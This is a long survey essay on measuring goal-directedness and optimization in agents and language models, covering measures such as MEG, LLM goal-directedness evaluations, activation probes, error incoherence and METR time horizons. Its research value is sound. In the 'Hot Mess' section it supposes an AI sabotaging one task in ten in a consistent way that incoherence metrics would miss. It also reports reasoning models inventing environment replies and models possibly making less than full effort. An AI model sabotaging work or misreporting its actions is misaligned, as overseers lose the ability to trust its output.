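The list has no counterpart to Shannon's condition that uncertainties about independent events add, which produced his logarithm. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought a similar rule for optimization was the most interesting direction left, but they had not worked out how to formulate it and had no plans to continue.

Simple cases show that the rule would be hard to satisfy. Suppose the gardener tends two seedlings independently and cares only about how many survive. Yudkowsky's measure gives 0.9 bits for one seedling but only 1.69 for the pair. Garrabrant's gives 0.74 for one and 1.25 for the pair, because the smallest change that achieves the same average links the fates of the two seedlings. The swapped version does add in this case, giving 1.06 bits for the pair, but for two different tasks the total can be less than the sum of the separate values.

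They also mention the property that scores for consecutive steps add up, so that going from *p* to *q* and then from *q* to *r* scores the same in total as going directly from *p* to *r*. Garrabrant's measure lacks this property. Raising survival from 50 to 70 per cent scores 0.13 bits and raising it from 70 to 90 scores 0.22, for a total of 0.35, but raising it directly from 50 to 90 scores 0.74. The swapped version doesn't add up either. Gains in expected utility do add up if the unit stays fixed, but this leads back to the uninteresting measure of Proposition 1.

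Others have used additivity for related quantities. In *A conversion between utility and information*, Ortega and Braun (2009) required the reward for coffee and a croissant to equal the reward for coffee plus the reward for a croissant once one has coffee. They also assumed that more desirable events are more probable, and proved that reward must then be a positive constant times the logarithm of probability. This is nearly the reverse of Yudkowsky's idea, because here an improbable event is by definition undesirable. The reward describes what a system tends to do, and does not increase when the system achieves something improbable.

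Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, come closer to Shannon's method, but they measure a person's power, not optimization. In their formula, power is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where C is the person's chance of attaining a given goal, discounted for delay, and the sum runs over all possible goals. A person who can attain any one of 8 goals for certain has 3 bits. With 4 more goals in an unconnected part of life there are 32 combinations, which gives 3 + 2 = 5 bits. Their other axioms would allow any increasing function of the sum, and additivity forces the logarithm. But the axioms say only that ζ is greater than 1 (Heitzig and Potham favour 2), and someone has to supply the list of goals. They have analysed small examples on paper and left experiments for later.

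MacDermott's next attempt, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), kept the two invariance conditions but dropped the search for additivity. It measures how well a goal predicts behaviour. For a single choice between two actions, an agent that takes the better one 90 per cent of the time scores 0.53 bits, the same score as Garrabrant's measure gives with the order swapped. An agent that takes the worse one 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.53 bits, so the new measure is not strictly monotonic.

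## Goal-directedness measured by prediction, 2018 to 2025

MacDermott's measure comes from a view about minds that Dennett had defended since the 1970s. We can predict a chess computer's next move by working through its circuits, or by asking which move would be rational for a player who wants to win. Dennett calls the second method the intentional stance. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) classifies anything we can predict this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". On this view, a system has goals to the extent that assuming it has them helps us predict it. Because predictions can be more or less successful, the view suggests a way to measure goal-directedness, but anyone using it must choose what to compare the predictions with.

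### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compared two ways to explain a system's behaviour, as a device that responds to its inputs by a fixed rule or as an agent that chooses actions to serve a goal. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. The neural network that suggests moves for AlphaGo, a Go program, also follows a fixed rule, but "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than the huge list of numbers needed to write out that rule. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

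Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a probability. Let A be the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, and D its probability if the system is a device. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, then

P(agent) = A / (A + D)

A is an average over many possible goals, with some allowance for mistakes, and D is an average over many possible rules.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to what is in the square ahead and to its own last move. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which allows about 3 × 10¹⁴ fixed rules. An agent has the goal of reaching one of the four balloons and usually takes an optimal step towards it. The odds below follow from the team's published probabilities.

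| Behaviour | More likely | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | device | 300 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another (agents keep one goal) | device | 1 trillion to 1 |
| The same path (agents may change goals) | agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |

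The clumsy walk gives higher odds that the system is an agent than the direct walk does, probably because it is longer and so provides more evidence. The odds therefore measure how confident an observer should be, not how strongly the system pursues its goal. They also depend heavily on the hypotheses considered. Allowing agents to change goals reverses trillion-to-one odds for the same path. For a system that turned whenever it met a wall, the odds favored a device by more than ten million to one, but "avoid walls" was not among the four goals considered.

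Another weakness is that the formula allows only two hypotheses. For the random walk, it gives a 92 per cent probability that the system is a device, even though a predictor that gave each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would do better than either hypothesis.

Orseau and colleagues suggest a general version that gives shorter programs more weight, as the universal intelligence measure does. One can then describe any agent as a device whose program contains a planner and a goal, so the evidence for an agent can never exceed the length of the planner in bits. Also penalizing devices for computing time largely removes this limit. But then everything may look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the time agents spend planning. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of each goal twice, without giving a deeper reason.

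In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), McGregor, timorl and Virgo describe how to construct, for any system whose responses contain no randomness, a goal and a set of beliefs that make its actual behaviour the only optimal one. They suppose the system believes that any other action would ruin its chances forever. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they prove this result and question whether the method proposed by Orseau and colleagues can distinguish agents from non-agents. The theorem does not refute the method, since an observer can give such contrived goals very little weight. But the observer must then justify the weights, and McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework provides no way to determine which goals are more natural than others.

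### Would it act differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use the rock to argue that one cannot recognize an agent only by what it does.

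Their main example is a mouse on ice, with a square on either side. It moves the way it chooses three times in four and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the right only 10 per cent of the time, going left becomes better. The mouse passes the test if it switches to the left after having a chance to learn of the change.

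Further experiments separate ends from means. The mouse should also adapt if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way. If it stops adapting to the ice when its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, its position was only a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such experiments to find which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which of them belong to the same agent. They prove that the algorithm is correct under several assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change.

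The result is yes or no, and it depends on what the system includes. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would keep cooling a cold room if someone connected it to a cooler instead of a heater. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently for a cooler. Most AI systems trained by trial and error are similar, since the finished policy is fixed but retraining would change it. Kenton and colleagues see this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

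MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both this definition and the later measure. In the later paper, MacDermott and colleagues object that the algorithm requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", which control how the others behave, and that the theory does not specify which variables to label. The same mouse counts as an agent if the causal model includes such variables, but not if the model omits them.

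### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues ask how much better than chance we can predict a system by assuming that it optimizes a given utility function. If we assumed that it always took the best action, a single mistake would refute the assumption. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) therefore allows for every level of competence. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find every expected utility that some policy could attain.
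2. For each one, take the most random policy that attains it, meaning the one with the highest entropy. This policy pursues the goal to that extent and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible.
3. Use each of these policies to predict the actual behaviour. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the action taken, added up over all the decisions.
4. Take the highest score and subtract the score of a predictor that treats all actions as equally likely.

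In symbols,

MEG = max E[Σ (ln q(action) − ln 1/*n*)]

Here *q* is one of the policies from step 2, *n* is the number of actions available at each decision, and the average is over the system's actual behaviour.

Suppose the cheese is equally often on the left and on the right, and a mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese has a utility of −1. A policy that goes towards the cheese with probability *r* has an expected utility of 2*r* − 1, so there is one most random policy for each value of *r* from 0 to 1. As a predictor of our mouse, its score is

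0.8 ln *r* + 0.2 ln(1 − *r*)

The score is highest, at −0.50, when *r* is 0.8. It is −0.53 when *r* is 0.7 and −0.54 when *r* is 0.9. Guessing left or right at random scores ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best predictor makes no mistakes and scores zero, so its MEG is 0.69 nats, or one bit.

MEG can also be read as the average evidence per trial that the mouse has a goal rather than acting by pure chance. At 0.19 nats per trial, an observer needs about 24 trials to reach odds of 100 to 1, compared with 7 for the perfect mouse. This reading concerns what an observer can learn rather than what the mouse can achieve.

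MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the measure. The first is that shifting or rescaling the utilities does not change the score, because the same policies still tie in expected utility. Methods that infer goals from behaviour often lack this property. A common one gives each action a probability proportional to e^U, where U is its expected utility. With this predictor the perfect mouse would score 0.57 nats, or 0.67 if someone doubled the utilities. The policies in step 2 have the form e^(βU) instead, with β chosen to predict best. For the 80 per cent mouse, β is ln 2, and doubling the utilities halves β, so the score stays the same.

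The second property is that MEG always lies between zero and the sum of ln *n* over all the decisions. A completely random policy scores zero, and a policy that is the only optimal one reaches the maximum. The third is that a system scores zero for any utility it cannot affect. MEG is therefore zero for a goal that gives every outcome the same utility, since knowing it does not help predict behaviour. This deals with an old puzzle that Abel and colleagues mention, which is that such a goal is consistent with anything a system does because all behaviour is optimal for it.

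### When the goal is unknown

An investigator may suspect that a video recommender is trying to change its users' preferences without knowing in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues calculate MEG for every utility function in a set and take the highest value. The set can include all utility functions of a chosen variable. For a mouse and its cheese, there are only three to consider, since the mouse can like cheese, dislike it or be indifferent.

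They also prove that if a system's actions can affect a later result only through an intermediate step, the system is at least as goal-directed towards that step as towards the result. An agent with a goal for next week must therefore also appear goal-directed about tomorrow, so an observer doesn't have to wait a week for evidence. Wentworth's theorem about optimization over a distance is similar, because there too the measured quantity cannot grow along a chain of effects.

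For a known goal, the algorithm starts with a guess for β and works backwards from the last decision to find the policy that this β predicts. It raises β if the actual system gets more utility than the predicted policy, and lowers β if the system gets less. The score has a single peak, so the search cannot get stuck at a lower one. For an unknown goal, a neural network supplies the utilities, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with β. This search can stop at a peak that is not the highest, so the result is only a lower bound on MEG. Both versions need a way to run other policies in the same environment, so recordings of the system's behaviour are not enough.

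MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the top right, and a cliff runs along the top edge between them. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the agent one square further up. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for each cliff square and −1 for every other square.

In one experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and measured the optimal policy each time.

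| Length of goal (squares) | MEG for the actual reward (nats) | MEG for an unknown goal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

They say the middle column falls because doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies do well. This seems right for the first three rows but does not explain why the score rises again at four squares. The last column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the actual reward does. In the first row, the unknown-goal score should be at least as high as the known-goal score if the network can represent the actual reward. It is lower, so the search probably missed the best utility function.

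The other experiment used policies that depart from the best action with a fixed probability. When that probability was 10 per cent, MEG for the actual reward was 2.4 nats. It fell to 0.20 at 50 per cent and almost to zero at 70 per cent. The unknown-goal scores were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.10 respectively. The score of 26.1 is surprisingly low compared with the 37.8 for an optimal policy. A likely reason is that these policies make mistakes as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, while the policies in step 2 mostly make mistakes that lose little reward and so predict this behaviour badly. If so, MEG depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes as well as the number.

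### What the number depends on

A mouse that makes ten separate choices, each right 80 per cent of the time, scores 1.93 nats, almost three times the score of a perfect mouse with one choice. This result makes sense for a measure of evidence, but it means that we cannot use raw scores to tell which of two systems is more goal-directed if one faces a larger problem.

Dividing a mouse's score by the maximum gives a share that still depends on which actions someone lists, because the maximum does. With the original list, the 80 per cent mouse gets 28 per cent and the perfect mouse gets 100 per cent. Suppose we add two moves that only bump into walls, and neither mouse ever uses them. The perfect mouse's raw score doubles to 1.39 nats, and the other mouse's share of the maximum rises from 28 to 48 per cent, although both behave as before. Yudkowsky's measure similarly depended on which outcomes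 someone listed.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 nats. MacDermott and colleagues think this is reasonable, because consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They mention that one could make the score negative for anything that does worse than chance, as a later measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) does. But the mouse might want the cheese and be mistaken about where it is. Dennett's stance involves attributing beliefs as well as desires, and MEG leaves beliefs out. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a proof that errors in an agent's picture of the world limit what anyone can infer about its goals.

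The choice of variables affects the score even more. If a system's own actions count as outcomes, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score, since its goal could be to do exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues used much the same construction. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring goals over other variables, such as positions on a grid, and they warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. The score can be misleadingly low if an investigator leaves out the variable that a system's goal concerns.

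MEG can also count an accident as goal-directed behavior. If we treat the rock's size as a choice among eight, and only one size blocks the pipe, the rock scores ln 8 = 2.08 nats. If we try the same rock in pipes of all eight widths, it blocks only one, which is no better than chance, so it scores zero. The mouse example avoids this problem because the cheese is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG under deliberate changes to the environment, as in Kenton and colleagues' test, but leave this for later work. Doing so might also help with another weakness they describe, which is that two policies that differ only in their first move can end up in different parts of the environment and get very different scores.

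### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Their first example is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse pursuing cheese cannot be distinguished from one wandering about. They conclude that the prediction-based definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

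The calculation gives the opposite result. The utility is −1 whatever the mouse does, so only one expected utility is attainable, and the most random policy that attains it chooses left or right with equal probability. Both this policy and guessing score ln ½ against any behaviour, so MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote but reply that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. They are equal, but only because the grid contains no cheese, so no behaviour provides evidence of whether the mouse likes it.

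In another of their cases, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the result may depend on how one formalizes the problem, since the mouse's moves affect where it ends up. But if both directions have the same utility, all policies again score equally, and MEG is zero.

The same behavior can fit goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar might want cheese, or cheddar, or this particular piece, or only to stop being hungry. Some of these possibilities are easy to test. If the mouse always picks cheddar over brie, it scores 0.69 nats for wanting cheddar and zero for wanting cheese of any kind. But one can always describe the goal in more detail, and no finite set of experiments rules out every alternative.

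MEG also tends to favour narrow goals. Suppose the mouse can take four paths, two of which lead to cheese, and it always takes the same one of those two. The goal of getting cheese scores 0.69 nats, and the goal of getting cheese by that path scores 1.39. Yet the mouse may take that path out of habit rather than preference. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could penalize complicated utility functions, but that requires choosing a language for measuring complexity. Universal intelligence has the same problem because it requires choosing a reference machine.

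Rajcic and Søgaard also object that real agents respond to one another. They imagine two mice that smell the same cheese, see each other's decisions and move at the same time. Each decision then depends on the other, so the causal model contains a loop and the usual calculation fails. They add that methods from game theory can handle such loops, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

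The example is odd because neither mouse can see a decision the other has not yet made, and if each sees only the other's earlier moves, there is no loop. We can also calculate MEG for one mouse without solving a game, by treating the other's actual policy as part of the environment, but the result may be misleading. If the second mouse always reaches the cheese first, the first never eats any, so its MEG for eating cheese is zero even if it runs for the cheese every time. Without the rival, the same behaviour would score 0.69. Treating the rival's policy as fixed also hides bluffing, where one mouse moves away from the cheese to mislead the other. These limits are serious in practice, but they do not make the measurement subjective.

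Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, treats much the same fact as an advantage, because MEG makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated goals. Two investigators who agree on the environment, the actions and the utility function will both get 0.19 nats for the 80 per cent mouse. If they disagree about which goals to consider, they can be sure only that adding candidate goals never lowers the highest score. Rajcic and Søgaard's position is milder than their title, since they accept such measures as useful tools when researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

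Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a network's goal can be identified from its weights, which might avoid the need to choose goals in advance. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained a separate classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not encode goals directly, but one experiment with very simple networks is weak support for such a general claim.

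They would rather run realistic multi-agent simulations and watch for features such as persistence, without assuming any goals. But an observer who calls behaviour persistent has to say what goal it persists in pursuing, which again requires deciding whether the mouse is after cheese or cheddar.

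## Measuring goal pursuit in language models, 2025 to 2026

An experimenter can state a language model's goal in the prompt, rather than infer it from behavior as with an animal, and then measure how fully the model pursues it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues did this with eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities toward the goal, so a weak model that uses all of its ability is more goal-directed than a strong model that uses only part of its ability.

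### Ability and effort

The formula is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the average for random actions, and R* is the best average that the model's abilities allow. A model scores 1 if it uses its abilities fully and 0 if it acts at random. A score above 1 would mean that the estimate of its abilities was too low.

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time does 0.3 better than random moves, which would do so half the time. If its sense of smell is too poor for it to do better, it scores 0.3/0.3 = 1. If it could manage 95 per cent, it scores 0.3/0.45 = 0.67. MEG is 0.19 nats in both cases because it does not depend on what the mouse could have done.

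Shifting or rescaling the points for a task doesn't change the score. The formula has the form that Proposition 1 requires, a gain in expected utility divided by a unit, and it specifies the unit, which Proposition 1 left open. But each model's own abilities determine that unit, so the scores don't show which of two models achieves more.

Nobody can observe R* directly. Everitt and colleagues estimated it in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10 per cent. In the first task, Information Gathering, the model has to build the highest tower it can from two blocks. The estimate takes four steps:

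1. Ask the model only to find the height of one block. Repeat this many times and record its errors.
2. Take the true block heights from the tower task and add one of these errors, picked at random, to each.
3. Choose the two blocks that now look tallest and record their true combined height.
4. Do this 10,000 times and take the average.

With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the two tallest average 17.5. If a model's measuring errors lower the best average it could achieve to 17.3, and its actual towers average 16.6, it scores (16.6 − 15)/(17.3 − 15) = 0.70.

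There are three other tasks. In Cognitive Effort, the model is given the blocks' heights and must divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In Plan and Execute, it must also build the towers, while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and a fifth of the status messages contain irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The Combined task is the same, except that the model must measure the blocks first.

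Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, near 1, though apparently slightly below it on Information Gathering and the Combined task. Most other models fell further below 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built suboptimal towers.

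Goal-directedness scores differed from plain task performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but the two leaders had very high goal-directedness scores on it because they built towers as well there as when building was all they had to do. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building on its own but did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

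The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the four scores use the same estimates of planning ability. Two further tests did not use the formula. One counted the measurements a model took when it only had to find a height, and the other recorded how far a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Both gave a similar order, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash in the first and the Gemini models in the second.

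The method assumes that models try hard on the small tasks. If a model also makes less than full effort on them, R* is too low and its score is too high. A long conversation might also make a model worse at everything, but the Gemini models generally did better when an experimenter led them through the same steps in one long conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level of its estimated ability.

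Everitt and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops after one measurement might be fully directed towards being brief and finishing promptly. They also left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies, so the scores come from an older kind of model than those now in use.

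### Looking inside the model

A model can also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings, and its behaviour alone may not show this. Some researchers have therefore examined activations, the numbers a network calculates internally as it processes text.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) is an early attempt to measure goal pursuit. It compares two ways to produce a policy: inventing a random reward and finding a nearly optimal policy for it, or picking a policy at random. A policy's goal-directedness is how many times more likely the first method is to produce it than the second. Xu and Rivera estimate this ratio with a trained classifier. If the classifier gives a policy an 80 per cent chance of having come from the first method, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In simulated worlds with ten states, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed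 where it was, which goal-directed policies did less often.

Xu and Rivera count a policy as more goal-directed if it earns a reward in only a few situations, because it has to look further ahead. They extended this idea to language models by analogy, training versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on maths problems. One version learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and another from a single random token. A classifier learned to tell the two apart by their activations. It then correctly ordered models trained on different maths problems by whether they had learned from one token, ten tokens or all of them, so the activations do contain information about the training method. But Xu and Rivera did not test whether the one-token models behaved in a more goal-directed way, and there is little reason to expect it, since predicting one token takes no more planning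 than predicting all of them.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues combined the two approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square in grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, which it saw in full as text. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its moves, but adding a key with no use did. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves in those grids were towards it, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in games.

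Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network, called a probe, to decode a map of the grid from the model's activations. The probe identified roughly 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. This let the researchers check whether a move that was wrong on the true map was right on the decoded map.

| Grids | Moves optimal on the true map (%) | Moves optimal on the decoded map (%) | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map (%) |
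|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |
| Few walls | 94.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Mazes | 66.6 | 65.8 | 37.4 |
| Average over all sizes | 86.9 | 82.5 | 57.9 |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the mistakes come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. However, the last column needs a comparison with chance. Where there are few walls, two of the four directions are often equally good, so up to about half of the mistakes would count as correct moves even on a meaningless map. In a maze, only one direction is right, so the share would be perhaps a quarter to a third. 88.4 is well above chance, but 37.4 is not far above it.

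They also report that 83.9 per cent of moves were optimal on both maps. This cannot be a share of all moves if only 82.5 per cent were optimal on the decoded map, so it is probably a share of the moves that were optimal on the true map.

The two methods therefore agree fairly well when the model moves well, but they can disagree about its mistakes. Overall, the decoded map predicts the moves slightly worse than the true map does. It does better if a move counts as correct for any of several likely positions of the agent and goal, but this gives each move more chances to be correct. It is also unclear whether the model uses the map that the probe reads. Editing the activations changed the model's moves only when the researchers edited every layer at once.

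### Consistent and random errors

A system that pursues the wrong goal should tend to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether the failures of language models look like goal pursuit. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its answers are right on average but scattered.

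"The Hot Mess of AI" (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent, meaning that a larger share of the error came from variance rather than bias, as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but even among repeated attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, and perhaps less, on the hardest. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts, and left the bias unchanged.

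Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The measure is easy to misread, so the table below applies the squared-error version, one of three they tried, to a question with four possible answers.

| Share of answers that are correct | Incoherence if the wrong answer is always the same | Incoherence if the wrong answers are spread evenly |
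|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.93 |

For a model that is usually right, the measure hardly distinguishes one repeated mistake from random ones. An AI that sabotaged one job in ten, always in the same way, would look incoherent, so high incoherence is poor evidence against an occasional wrong goal. This does not explain away the main finding, that models were more incoherent on questions that took longer. The models were also less accurate on those questions, and in both columns lower accuracy means lower incoherence.

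Low incoherence does not prove that a model has a goal, because a false belief about chemistry would also make a model repeat the same mistake. Hägele and colleagues add that their tasks had clear right answers and that they believe the training rewards had no serious flaws. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve.

### Time horizons and pretraining loss

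The best-known measurements of AI progress come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and not from a theory of agents. METR records how long skilled people take to do software tasks. It then gives the tasks to models and estimates each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. According to METR (2026), the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a faster rate, doubling about every four months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements and reported their finding in a paper titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

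The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast they double.

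A model with a 10-hour time horizon is not necessarily twice as capable as one with a 5-hour horizon, even though hours form a ratio scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has an interval scale, so none can show whether progress is speeding up. Thermometer makers had the same problem when they could not tell which fluid expanded evenly.

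METR also finds that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Long tasks need long human trials. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, for example, would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. In January 2026, METR reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Measuring a horizon at 99 per cent success is also difficult because, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it would require many more tasks, and very short ones. METR adds that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, where success often depends on other people and a computer cannot score it.

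The November update therefore included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on such tasks too, but someone has to judge the results.

Pretraining loss is closer to a central quantity in one respect, because it comes from Shannon's theory. Before any other training, a language model learns to predict text one token at a time. If it gives the token that comes next a probability of 1/4, its loss on that token is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. The average loss is the number of bits per token needed to store the text using the model's predictions. It therefore has a true zero and an operational meaning, though that meaning concerns compression rather than goals.

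In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed using this loss to compare AI developers and to help set shared safety standards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as a proposed "central measure" of a model's intelligence. But the loss depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI used its own code, so another company's loss on different text would not be comparable.

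### Do the measures rank models alike?

Nobody knows whether the different measures of goal pursuit agree. Hägele and colleagues tested none of the eight models that Everitt and colleagues tested, and the two studies of activations used one basic model each. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found that the field has no standard definition of an agent and no standard set of tests for one.

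In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near the top both for goal-directedness and on METR's tasks. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google designed for speed and low cost, was about as goal-directed as Claude, so the two rankings would probably differ further down.

The other measures have more models in common. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to a set of machine-learning problems and gives GPT-5 a horizon of 14.5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 37.7 hours. METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*) and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Both measures rank Opus 4.6 higher, but the WeirdML horizon is about 6 times METR's for GPT-5 and about 3 times METR's for Opus 4.6, so no single multiplier converts one scale to the other.

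Pretraining loss can fail even to rank models by capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of o3's advantage probably came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage.

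The trends in loss and capability also differ. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before, but two indices of capability show no such break. METR's researchers hypothesize that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

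A measure can have some value even if it disagrees with another about order. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 °C, so a water thermometer would rank 1 °C above 4 °C. People could reject it because other thermometers agreed with one another, and they could later explain why water gave the wrong order. The disagreement between loss and capability can also be explained, at least for o3.

Agreement between two tests of goal pursuit may mean little, because newer models are better at almost everything. Nearly any two tests would rank GPT-4 below Opus 4.6, even if neither measured goal pursuit. A better check would compare models of similar ability that differ in how fully they use it.

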